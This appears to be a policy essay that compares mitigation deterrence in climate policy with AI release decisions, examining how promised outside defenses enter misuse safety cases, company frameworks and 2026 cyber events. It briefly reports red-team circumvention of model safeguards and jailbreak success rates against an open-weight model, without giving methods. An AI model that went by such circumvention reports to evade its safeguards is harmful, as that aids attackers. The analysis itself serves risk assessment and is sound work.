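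Two results support the milder conclusion. In a parallel campaign, which asked people to "like" the group's page, the warning about removal made no significant difference to liberals or moderates, while the version that offered removal instead of cuts did worse than the baseline among liberals and conservatives. The newsletter results also give little sign that removal lured people away from emission cuts. If it had, the third version should have attracted more sign-ups than the baseline, but it attracted fewer, and the version that warned against removal did about as badly. People may have scrolled past a longer text about an unfamiliar technology, whatever the group said about it. The experiment probably measured attention more than willingness to cut emissions.

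A 2022 study by Hart, Raimi and two colleagues tests removal more directly. The Ford School describes it in *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*. Fulvi and Mintz-Woo report that information about removal either has no effect on how threatening people find climate change or makes them feel very slightly less threatened. When the researchers added information about the effects of climate change, people felt more threatened, which indirectly raised their support for climate policy.

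Other experiments have found effects in both directions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo list an American study from 2019 in which reading about geoengineering reduced support for emission cuts, another from 2021 in which it increased support for a carbon tax, and a German one in which it made people more willing to pay for cuts. The studies' methods differ so much that the conflict is hard to interpret.

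In 2022, Andrews, Delton and Kline ran a game in which some participants played citizens and others played policymakers. The citizens did not reduce their mitigation efforts when geoengineering became available. The policymakers expected at least some reduction, which made them reluctant to use geoengineering. A 2014 study that Fulvi and Mintz-Woo cite similarly found that people who worry about climate change tend to think the moral hazard will affect other people and politicians, but not themselves.

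How much this matters depends on whether deterrence works through public opinion. Corry (2025), discussing *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, doubts that it does. He writes that small effects on opinion are to be expected from a short text, and that it is "a huge leap" to conclude from them that nobody need worry about moral hazard. Merk and Wagner come close to agreeing, suggesting that the real effect may depend more on vested interests and on what policymakers believe the public thinks.

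The experiments are decent evidence that reading a paragraph about a technical remedy has little effect on ordinary Americans. They could hardly show whether a minister would postpone a carbon tax because an adviser had mentioned direct air capture.

### Governments and companies

Official plans leave plenty of room for carbon removal to displace emissions cuts. By February 2024, net zero pledges covered nearly 90% of national emissions, and more than half of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies had achieved, pledged or proposed a net zero strategy. Markusson, Buck and colleagues give these figures in *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, the introduction to a collection of six case studies. All six are European, a gap the editors acknowledge.

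Hougaard, who studied biochar in Denmark, argues that its large role in national climate policy allows the country's industrial, animal-heavy farming to continue. If biochar fails to expand as planned, nothing will have offset the farms' emissions. Researchers, companies and officials each promoted biochar for their own reasons, and together they helped this kind of farming continue without anyone having to intend it.

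Palm and colleagues studied petrochemical companies, which describe a future "circular" economy where machines take carbon from the air and factories turn it into plastic. This lets the companies present continued production as compatible with climate targets, so they have less need to set out plans for using less oil. Producing less plastic is barely part of this future. Carbon in plastic isn't stored permanently, so the companies are blurring the difference between removing carbon and storing it temporarily.

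The most concrete mechanism is in the European Union, where Brad and Schneider found that the rules do not fully separate removals from reductions, so a country can use carbon absorbed by forests and land to offset emissions from transport and some other sectors. In a study of forestry, Stanley found that measuring the carbon in trees more accurately produces more carbon credits even though the trees hold no more carbon. Buyers can use the extra credits to justify extra emissions.

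These studies show that some rules permit removal to replace emissions cuts, that some industries gain from this, and that some official documents barely mention the alternatives. They mostly don't identify a cut that someone would otherwise have made. Markusson and colleagues conclude that promoting removal systematically reduces the pressure to cut emissions "or introduces risks of this happening". The case studies support the claim about risks much better than the claim that promoting removal actually reduces the pressure.

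Work on national and corporate pledges has the same limit. *Implications of states' dependence on carbon dioxide removal* (Stuart-Smith, White and colleagues, 2025) examines what that dependence means for the Paris temperature goal. *Beyond doing both*, by Markusson et al., cites their work and a 2024 NewClimate Institute review of corporate climate pledges for the claim that governments and businesses are tempted to rely too much on removal. Möllersten and Obersteiner, who came up with bioenergy with carbon capture in 2001, go further. According to the Environmental Change Institute, they say that countries' reliance on removal leads to overconfidence and delays emissions cuts. Their claim deserves some weight, but only as an opinion.

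A country can also depend on carbon removal without delaying emissions cuts. It may rely on removal to reach net zero in 2050 and still be cutting emissions as fast as its politics would have allowed without that option.

### Whether the cuts would have happened anyway

Mitigation deterrence is the difference between the emissions cuts a country makes and the cuts it would have made if nobody had promised carbon removal. Researchers can observe only the cuts it makes.

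If a country planned to cut its emissions by 50 million tonnes, managed only 30 million, and filled the gap in its latest climate plan with 20 million tonnes of future removal, that would not show that removal deterred 20 million tonnes of cuts. A recession or a lost election might have caused the shortfall, and without removal the government would have missed its target and said so. Removal would then have given the government an excuse without deterring any cuts. The prospect of removal may even have had the opposite effect, by persuading the government to adopt such an ambitious target in the first place. Carton and colleagues accept that including removal may raise overall ambition.

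One wording of the definition makes the problem worse. The 2018 paper is about whether an intervention might "deter or delay desirable levels of mitigation", but nearly every government falls short of desirable levels, with or without removal. To say that removal caused a delay, a researcher has to compare actual cuts with the cuts that were likely without it, which may have been far below the desirable level.

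Structural researchers reply that this demand misunderstands the subject. Markusson and colleagues argue that deterrence connects so many places, industries and people that nobody can isolate it as a single piece of evidence. They are partly right, since nobody can compare our world with an identical one without carbon removal. But historians and courts regularly establish causes without experiments, by following particular decisions. It would be strong evidence if a draft law strictly limited farm emissions, the final version replaced that limit with biochar, and a memo explained the change. The case studies contain little evidence of this kind, judging by their editors' summary.

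Estimates of the possible damage do not show that delay has happened. Markusson et al. write that deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of 0.3 to 1.5°C beyond the 1.5°C limit, citing both McLaren and Grant et al. But McLaren's figures are a plausible worst case for the rest of the century, and a reader might easily take the sentence to mean that much of the damage has already occurred. Carbon Gap is more cautious in a 2023 paper on how to expand removal responsibly, calling the indirect risk of presenting removal as a "silver bullet" difficult to quantify.

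### Whether deterrence is the right worry

Some critics think the debate is about the wrong question. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, start from the comparison with insurance. An insurer can do little except set the terms and price of a policy, and must then accept whatever its customers do. A government has many more tools. If a new sea wall makes people feel safe enough to pollute more, the government can build the wall and add other measures to counter the effect. So whether the wall alone would deter emission cuts doesn't settle whether to build it.

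They propose replacing the idea of moral hazard with what they call risk-response feedback. Researchers would model the direct effects on the climate and the indirect effects on behavior of a whole package of policies, instead of asking about the side effects of one measure. The indirect effects can go in either direction, since a sea wall that makes some people complacent may remind others every day that the sea is rising.

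Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* that carbon removal could prolong the use of fossil fuels or bring net zero forward, depending on how governments design their policies. They favor setting separate requirements for emission cuts and removals.

Jebari and colleagues make two further claims that are harder to accept. First, they argue that policymakers don't need to choose between removal and emission cuts because they can do both. Policymakers can do both, but so could the governments in the European case studies, and the worry is about what they will do. Second, they argue that talk of moral hazard is itself a moral hazard because it spreads the idea that removal could replace cuts. That is possible, but it is a causal claim about a whole society with no counterfactual, and the claim it is supposed to undermine has the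 same weakness.

Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, suggest there may be an "inverse moral hazard", in which learning about a drastic remedy makes people want more emission cuts. They say this might happen with solar geoengineering because people may conclude that it won't work, find it crazy and immoral, or take the fact that scientists are considering it at all as a sign of how bad things have become.

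Some evidence supports this. Merk and Wagner describe an early experiment with about 650 people in which learning about solar geoengineering led participants to spend more on carbon offsets. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) ran a game in which players had to cooperate to limit climate damage, and varied how effective solar geoengineering was and how certain its effects were. Players generally cooperated more on cutting emissions when solar geoengineering was available.

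All of this evidence concerns a technology that many people find frightening. Carbon removal methods such as tree planting are unlikely to scare people into cutting emissions, and two of the three reasons (that the remedy is crazy, or a sign of desperation) apply weakly or not at all to most forms of removal. In the Facebook campaigns, no removal message drew significantly more support than the plain message about cutting emissions.

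The remaining objection is that if the world needs removal, worrying about deterrence could leave removal efforts short of money and political support. Fulvi and Mintz-Woo argue that opposition to removal is the actual moral hazard, because it obstructs something that has become necessary. They accept that removal is unjust in some ways, for example when it harms communities who had no say in it. But they think these injustices are worth tolerating during the transition, because climate change would do far more damage to future generations, mostly in poorer countries. They also cite Morrow, who pointed out in 2014 that a remedy can deter some emissions cuts and still do more good than harm.

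Removal needs deliberate support. Lebling, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Policymaking and governance*, call it above all a global public good, which means that everyone benefits whether or not they have paid. But this is an argument only against people who want to reject removal. Some do, such as the philosopher Henry Shue, whom Fulvi and Mintz-Woo name and who regards reliance on removal as an unfair transfer of risk to future generations. The researchers who developed the idea of mitigation deterrence mostly do not want to reject it. McLaren wants research to continue, and Markusson et al. warn that the world could end up with too little removal. Nor has anyone measured how much removal has been lost to worries about deterrence, so the claim that these worries do harm is no better documented than the claim that deterrence itself does.

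### "We need to do both"

People usually settle the argument by agreeing that the world must both cut emissions and remove carbon. Markusson et al. think this formula is often empty. A government can endorse it whether it expects emission cuts to make up 95% of the effort or 40%.

*Beyond doing both*, an opinion piece published in 2026, collects statements by scientists, companies and governments and arranges them from vague to precise. The vaguest is the idea of using carbon removal to "buy time", which few people now advocate openly, although many scenarios in effect allow it. The next is a plain call to both cut emissions and remove carbon. Carbonfuture, a company that runs a market for removal, compares the atmosphere to a bath in which someone must turn off the tap and also unplug the drain, but doesn't indicate which matters more. Other statements ask for rapid and deep cuts as well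 as removal, and some put cuts first. The Swiss environment office writes that removal is no panacea and that avoiding emissions remains the central element of its policy.

Even that doesn't satisfy Markusson and his co-authors, because it doesn't specify what putting cuts first would involve. They want people who promote removal to state roughly how much it can contribute and why it can't contribute more, which emissions will remain and in which sectors, and how fast everything else must fall. They cite as a model a 2023 Club of Rome statement that the world must stop using coal without carbon capture by 2050 and reduce its use of oil and unabated gas by 60 to 90%. These figures are specific enough to check a national plan against, unlike a promise to both cut emissions and remove carbon.

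This exposes a flaw in the advice of Jebari and colleagues, who recommend presenting geoengineering as a way to buy time for emission cuts. They expect this to reduce the temptation to substitute one for the other. Markusson and his co-authors place the same phrase at the bottom of their scale. Alvin Weinberg, the nuclear physicist who coined the term "technological fix", was already using it in the 1960s, and Wagner and Zizzamia summarize his view as that buying time is the best such a fix can do. But buying time helps only if someone uses that time, and describing geoengineering this way doesn't commit anyone to act by any date.

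There is little evidence that better wording changes what people do. When the Facebook group asked for "likes", liberals responded a little more often to the warning about removal than to the offer of removal instead of cuts (2.60% against 2.13%), but the newsletter campaign showed no such difference. Markusson et al. chose their examples to illustrate a scale, so the examples don't show how common the empty versions are. They also accept that careful language won't solve the problem by itself, and they quote a Swiss study by von Rothkirch and colleagues, who fear that merely mentioning the risk of deterrence may make removal look respectable without leading anyone to reduce that risk.

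### What carries over to another field

The arithmetic is the safest thing to borrow from climate research. If planners count a future remedy and present restraint toward the same total, and treat the remedy as certain, they will conclude that less restraint is needed. This is true even if they act in good faith, and it doesn't depend on a theory of psychology. It also applies to anyone who reviews the release of an AI model and subtracts the attacks that better defenses are expected to stop from the harm the model might do.

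The point about doing both also applies to AI release, since it is a matter of logic. A developer who promises to support both strong defenses and careful releases has not said how careful a release will be if the defenses are late.

McLaren's assumption that 70% of removal replaces emission cuts comes from climate scenarios and cannot be carried over to AI, for which no one has a comparable figure. Even in climate policy, the claim that promises have caused real delay is plausible but unproven, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an established law and apply it to software companies.

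The reassuring results apply just as poorly to AI release. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo tested members of the public who had 30 pence to give away. A few well-informed people decide whether to release an AI model, and their company may earn a great deal from it. They are more like the petrochemical firms in the European studies than like survey participants. We can't rely on inverse moral hazard either, because nobody knows whether a promised defense would alarm such people or relax them.

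A reviewer who suspects that a promised defense has replaced a precaution in a particular release therefore needs evidence from that release. The best evidence would be an early draft of the release plan that restricted access to the model and a later draft that relied on the defense instead.

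## Finding the promised defenses in a release argument

Reviewers may never see an early draft of a release plan, and the final version may not mention a promised defense by name. The defense may instead be assumed in an estimate of how many attacks would succeed, or in someone's view of how much harm society can take. Reviewers can find it more easily when every quantity in the argument has a known place.

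*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer's system is a hosted AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold.

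### Where a defense can enter

The developer estimates the harm to expect in a year as

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts in a year and $D$ is the damage from each success. The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. In it, $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to spend, since some give up after a few weeks and others persist for months. The developer calculates $R$ with and without the assistant. The difference, called uplift, has to stay below the threshold.

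The developer's own safeguards work by slowing attackers down. A red team, a group of people paid to get around the safeguards, measures how long it takes to extract answers to harmful requests. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and could get three a day from an unprotected model, which would take 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker doesn't reach the same chance of success until day 60, and many attackers will have quit by then.

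A misuse defense outside the model doesn't add to those 40 days. Clymer and colleagues mention that a developer might argue instead that models will improve "societal robustness", so releasing one is safe on net even if some people misuse it. They leave this argument out of their own case but identify where it would enter. Such a defense lowers either the damage from a successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds, whether or not the attacker has AI help.

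Two more places need checking. Suppose, for example, that criminals could use a new model to break into hospital computers and demand a ransom.

- **Fewer attempts.** Police arrest the gangs, or hospitals stop paying, and fewer criminals try. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, so a developer who lowers that number needs evidence from outside the model. This evidence is hard to check because an attack that nobody attempted leaves no trace.
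- **A lower chance of success.** Hospitals install security patches faster.
- **Less harm per success.** Good backups let a hospital restore its records in a day instead of a month.
- **A higher level of acceptable risk.** Reviewers decide that the country can cope with more attacks, perhaps because it has a capable emergency team, and they raise the threshold.

The raised threshold is the easiest of these to miss, because the risk estimate doesn't change. In the example safety case, the developer starts by turning the verbal risk levels in its safety framework into numbers, and the rest of the case assumes the resulting threshold. A reviewer who checks only the estimate will miss any defense the developer counted when setting the threshold.

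A made-up example shows two ways to get the sum wrong. Say there are 10 attempts a year, each success costs $1 billion, and the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected harm is $100 million a year without the model and $300 million with it, so the uplift is $200 million. If faster patching then halves every attacker's chance of success, the expected harm falls to $50 million without the model and $150 million with it, and the uplift falls to $100 million.

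Subtracting the old $100 million from the new $150 million gives the correct uplift only if the release itself causes the patching. Otherwise, the $50 million result understates the uplift, because it credits the release with patching that would have protected the hospitals anyway. A developer who calls a model "safe on net" therefore has to show that the release causes the patching. On these figures, it would have to cause enough patching to cut attackers' success from 3% to 1% for hospitals to be no worse off. A reviewer should also ask whether giving the model only to the people who do the patching would achieve as much.

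The other mistake is to count one defense twice. Suppose a model just meets a $100 million threshold after patching, and reviewers then double the threshold because the same patching has made hospitals more resilient. A model with twice the uplift would now pass too, although the hospitals have no additional protection.

### Why outside defenses are harder to check

The example developer tests its safeguards before release and keeps testing them afterwards. If the risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, but they simulated what would happen if someone found a method that defeated all the safeguards at once. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so responding within a month was fast enough. They also argue that the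 safeguards will stay in place, because nobody outside the company seems both able and motivated to remove them.

A developer can't offer much of this for a hospital's patching, because it can't test every hospital or order one to install an update. Clymer and colleagues' model can still calculate the effect of an outside defense, but only if somebody estimates how much that defense lowers the damage or the chance of success.

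Those estimates are mostly missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested. A national average is misleading when resilience is uneven, because attackers can pick a hospital that hasn't patched its software. And with so little testing, a developer who writes that better defenses will halve the damage has no evidence comparable to hours of red-teaming. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, even though it covers safeguards that a developer can test.

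### What the companies' frameworks let in

When AI companies write about mitigation, they mostly describe measures they run themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes filters that detect harmful content and access controls such as checking who a user is. Companies tend to use less precise wording when they bring in defenses run by others.

Some AI companies have adopted policies under which a plan to add a mitigation later doesn't count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before suitable mitigations can be put in place. Anthropic's original 2023 policy included such a commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by a research organization, the company committed to pause development and deployment if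 it couldn't implement adequate mitigations before reaching the next capability level.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone because, it argues, if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current.

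Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is fairly strict about the company's own safeguards. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must list the mitigations it has implemented by a stated date and assess the remaining risk. But the general expectations for these reports also mention mitigations that Anthropic "plan[s] to implement shortly". Anthropic promises to keep its later practice in line with the description or to track and report the changes. Readers can therefore learn of a broken promise, though possibly only in the next report, months after a release.

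A Risk Report could count outside defenses in two other places. Each report has to cover any other considerations "material to our risk analysis", which could include a government's plan to improve hospital security. It also has to explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks, and stronger cyber defense is an obvious benefit to claim. Claiming it would make a given amount of risk easier to accept without changing the risk estimate, which has the same effect as raising the threshold.

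Anthropic takes much more care with another outside factor, its competitors. If it judges that the industry is imposing high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models create much of that risk anyway, it must compare its models and mitigations with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe what it did to encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic has no similar procedure for decisions that rely on other people's defenses, although those decisions also use something outside the company to justify a risk.

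Anthropic's policy refers to outside defenses most clearly when it discusses AI that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons. Its planned mitigations include identifying the most worrying routes to an attack with such weapons and giving policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. This is worthwhile, but recommending a detection system doesn't put one in place. The policy does not claim that the recommendations lower the risk estimate, and Anthropic also promises to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models. A reviewer should make sure that nobody later counts the recommendations as a working detection system.

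OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses different terms. It requires a model that reaches "High" capability to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. OpenAI commits to confirming internally, and showing outsiders, that these safeguards are sufficient, which is wording that suits measures the company can test.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the "residual risk" and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for defenses, so its size depends on which defenses the group counted. An outside reviewer should ask for a list of those defenses and the status of each on the day of the decision.

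OpenAI, too, may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported. Under that condition, a developer could relax a safeguard and cite a defense in its place, arguing that better security elsewhere keeps overall risk from rising.

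In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. A reviewer therefore has to check which version of the framework applied on the day of the decision.

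### A threshold that moves with society

Tse and colleagues explicitly include outside defenses in the threshold in their framework for open-weight models, which came out of Concordia AI and Z.AI. They ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions.

The deployment environment is the setting where people will run the model, including the local rules, any oversight and the infrastructure that depends on the model. For an open-weight model this could be a hospital, a bank or a teenager's bedroom, and the developer won't know which.

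The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues divide the people who could do so into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI company. These groups can't be assessed separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to run.

Enabling capability is the model's ability to make an attack possible. With open weights, the developer has to consider what a well-resourced actor could train the model further to do, which may be much more than the released version will do. An open-weight model can therefore cross a threshold at a lower apparent capability than a hosted one.

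Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include teaching people to recognize misinformation, improving cybersecurity, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threat source and the capability together create more risk than society's resilience can absorb. The developer judges this by weighing all four dimensions together, with no separate test for each and no common unit. This avoids false precision, given how little anyone can measure. But two reasonable reviewers could reach opposite answers about the same model, and a developer who wants to release can easily make optimistic assumptions about resilience.

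The dimensions also overlap, so the same defense could be counted twice. A hospital's security could count as part of the deployment environment, because it makes an attack less likely, and again as part of resilience, because it makes an attack easier to withstand. A reviewer can prevent this by listing each defense under only one dimension.

Another difficulty is deciding which society to assess. Tse and colleagues refer to the "receiving society", but once a developer publishes the weights, every society receives them. DNA checks in one country don't cover a laboratory that takes orders in another. For harms that cross borders, such as an epidemic, the country with the weakest defenses matters more than the developer's own.

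Judging resilience strictly at the time of release rules out one of the main safety arguments for open weights. Tse and colleagues argue that publishing a model can strengthen resilience because defenders can adapt it and run it on their own machines. They add that this lowers overall risk only if defenses develop and spread faster than open-weight capabilities improve and reach attackers. But on the day of release, defenders haven't had the model yet, so this added resilience doesn't exist. A developer can partly address this by giving defenders access before publishing the weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

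Developers may also struggle to tell after release whether they judged resilience correctly. Tse and colleagues describe the monitoring of released open-weight models as underdeveloped, and cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as an example of a developer acknowledging this. If a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues' framework leaves only responses by the wider ecosystem, which has to rely on whatever defenses exist by then.

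### Four classes of defense

After finding a defense, a reviewer needs to establish to what extent it existed when the developer decided on release. Most defenses fall into one of four classes.

- **Working now:** the people or systems at risk already have the protection.
- **Funded and scheduled:** a named organization has the money and has set a date.
- **Announced:** the organization that would do the work has said it will, but the money or the date is missing.
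- **Merely assumed:** nobody able to deliver the defense has undertaken to do so. It may appear as a trend, a hope or a recommendation to somebody else.

A developer can announce only defenses it controls, such as its own filter. If it urges ministers to build a government detection network, the network stays in the "assumed" class until the ministers respond.

Several phrases from the companies and researchers illustrate this. Some come from OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals for strengthening cyber defense. None of them is a claim for credit in a particular release, but any of them could appear in such a claim.

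| Phrase | Defense in question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigations "in place" (Anthropic) | The company's own safeguards | Working now, if tests bear it out |
| "plan to implement shortly" (Anthropic) | The company's own safeguards | Announced, until there is a date and a budget |
| "policy recommendations for early detection and response" (Anthropic) | A system to detect attacks with new weapons | Merely assumed |
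| "defender's window" (OpenAI) | Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them | Merely assumed, except where defenders already do it |
| "underfunded maintenance and recovery" (OpenAI) | Better upkeep of ordinary computer systems | Merely assumed, because the money is missing |
| "societal robustness" (Clymer and colleagues) | Unspecified | Merely assumed |
| "mandatory DNA sequence checks by providers" (Tse and colleagues) | Screening of DNA orders | Depends on the country and on whether providers comply |

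"Defender's window" is the phrase in the table that is easiest to mistake for a defense. OpenAI uses it to mean a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. That period gives people time to build defenses, but it doesn't ensure that they will. A hospital with no security staff gets no benefit from the extra time, and OpenAI itself lists weak access controls and insecure software among problems that have persisted for decades.

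A defense can move up a class, as one of Anthropic's did in 2026. In February the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. It set a deadline of January 1, 2027, and said in advance how it would judge success. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, because this was a research problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on October 6. The method would therefore have counted as scheduled for a June release and as working for a November one. Anthropic controlled the staff and computers it needed, but a model developer almost never has that control when a defense depends on a hospital or a DNA supplier.

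Many defenses require several steps, and a defense belongs in the same class as its weakest step. "Faster patching" requires someone to find the flaw, someone to write the fix and every hospital to install it. AI may already find flaws, and the software vendor may pay a team to write fixes, but if nobody has arranged for small hospitals to install them, those hospitals' protection is only assumed. Clymer and colleagues give the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defense research agency DARPA, as an example of work on finding and fixing flaws automatically. A winning tool can work perfectly in the competition and still be unknown to the local water company.

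The last check is to repeat the estimate, counting only the defenses that are working now and setting the threshold where it would be without the others. In the hospital example, the threshold was $100 million, and the model met it only after patching had halved the uplift. The release therefore passes only if the patching is already working. If it has just been announced, the uplift on the day of release is $200 million, and the case for release depends on someone else keeping a promise to patch.

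## Checking whether the climate comparison holds

The hospital example is invented, but software makers faced a real version of it in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave selected defenders access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing but did not release it to the public. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

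About five months after the announcement, anyone could download a model with similar skills, Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time in simulated tests. (They were writing for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models.)

These events, and others from the same months, offer a case for each of McLaren's three types of deterrence, though none fits perfectly.

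### Three cases from 2026

The AI equivalent of substitution and failure is a release that relies on a defense that arrives late. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Glasswing's members were to find and patch flaws in their own code before Mythos or a similar model became widely available. Anthropic offered them $100 million in credits for using Mythos and gave $4 million to organizations that maintain open-source software.

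After finding a flaw, defenders still have to deploy a fix, which takes time. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the median fix for the Firefox browser took 19 days to reach a released version, even though Firefox updates itself and is close to the best case for defenders. Companies typically need many weeks or months to deal with a flaw in their own systems. When a smaller version of GLM-5.3 came out, the software developer jyn wrote in *a year to fix security* that deploying the fixes was the hard part that remained. Many machines probably still had flaws that Glasswing had found months earlier.

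This is a case of failure, but perhaps not of substitution. There is no evidence that Z.AI dropped a precaution because it expected others to patch. It added one by first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Anthropic held its model back while the patching went on, which is the opposite of substitution.

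The equivalent of rebound is a defensive tool that also helps attackers. ARTEX is an openly available program whose AI agents try to break into a network so that its owner can find the weak points first. According to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), Microsoft found that a hacking group aligned with China had used ARTEX against more than 2,250 organizations, with about 2,900 login attempts a minute. In some cases the group gained privileged access in under three hours. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles and nobody reads them before publication, so the details need confirming.

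Even a patch can cause a rebound. By comparing a program before and after a fix, an attacker can find the flaw and attack everyone who hasn't installed the new version. This is called an N-day exploit, and AI makes the comparison quicker. A tool that helps defenders fix a hundred flaws could help attackers exploit a thousand, so the harm can exceed the promised benefit, as it can with carbon removal.

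An imagined offset would occur if several developers each counted the same public defense, for example if OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.AI each judged a release acceptable because the industry was patching faster. OpenAI's Daybreak program resembles Glasswing, and both depend on the same people for fixes, such as the small teams that maintain free software and the administrators who install updates.

The comparison only partly holds here. When four parties claim the same 100 tonnes of stored carbon, at least three of them are wrong. But once a hospital patches a flaw, attackers can't exploit it, whichever model they use, so all three developers can correctly count that patch.

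Counting the same defense more than once is a mistake when the defense can run out. Suppose an emergency team can handle ten serious break-ins a month, and three developers each expect their release to cause five. Each concludes that the team can cope, but if their estimates are right, the team will face fifteen. The *Wall Street Journal* reported some sign of such strain in October, when the people who respond to cyberattacks were overstretched. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, interprets this as the system working. That may be right, but the responders had little capacity to spare.

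### Attackers choose their targets

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whoever emits it, which is why McLaren could convert tonnes into degrees. An AI model, however, causes no misuse harm until somebody chooses to misuse it and succeeds. Lambert describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, though a criminal would still have had to get people to visit.

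A late defense may therefore do no harm, if attackers are slow or have other plans. More than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of much change, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". Two of the flaws were in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and the patch for them was itself a promised defense until it came out. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that the pair had no patch when the news broke, and that emergency fixes were scheduled after details leaked.

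Lambert now largely stands by the earlier view but is "nervous about it". The events of October are weak evidence either way, because Lambert doesn't trace the flaws to GLM-5.3 and a disclosure often means that someone found a flaw in time to fix it. People have also been predicting a digital Pearl Harbor since the early 2000s, and none has happened. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested AI models for cyber capabilities, argues that AI has so far favored defenders.

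A carbon removal industry that falls 10% short of its promise still takes 90% of the promised tonnes out of the air. But a security program that reaches 90% of hospitals may prevent far less than 90% of the harm, because attackers can pick the hospitals that haven't patched.

In AI, copies of a published model and unfixed software flaws also build up. According to Le Fil IA, a flaw disclosed in October in GitLab, a software development platform, had been there since 2014 and had the highest possible severity score. Neither an old flaw nor a downloaded model does damage by itself, but each remains available to the next person who wants to use it.

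### Months instead of decades

In the climate models, the promised removal is often more than forty years away. AI defenses have much less time.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The simulation had no defenders fighting back, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting what would happen to a real company.

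CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also found a gap of about four months for GLM-5.2. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model's successor, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leaders.

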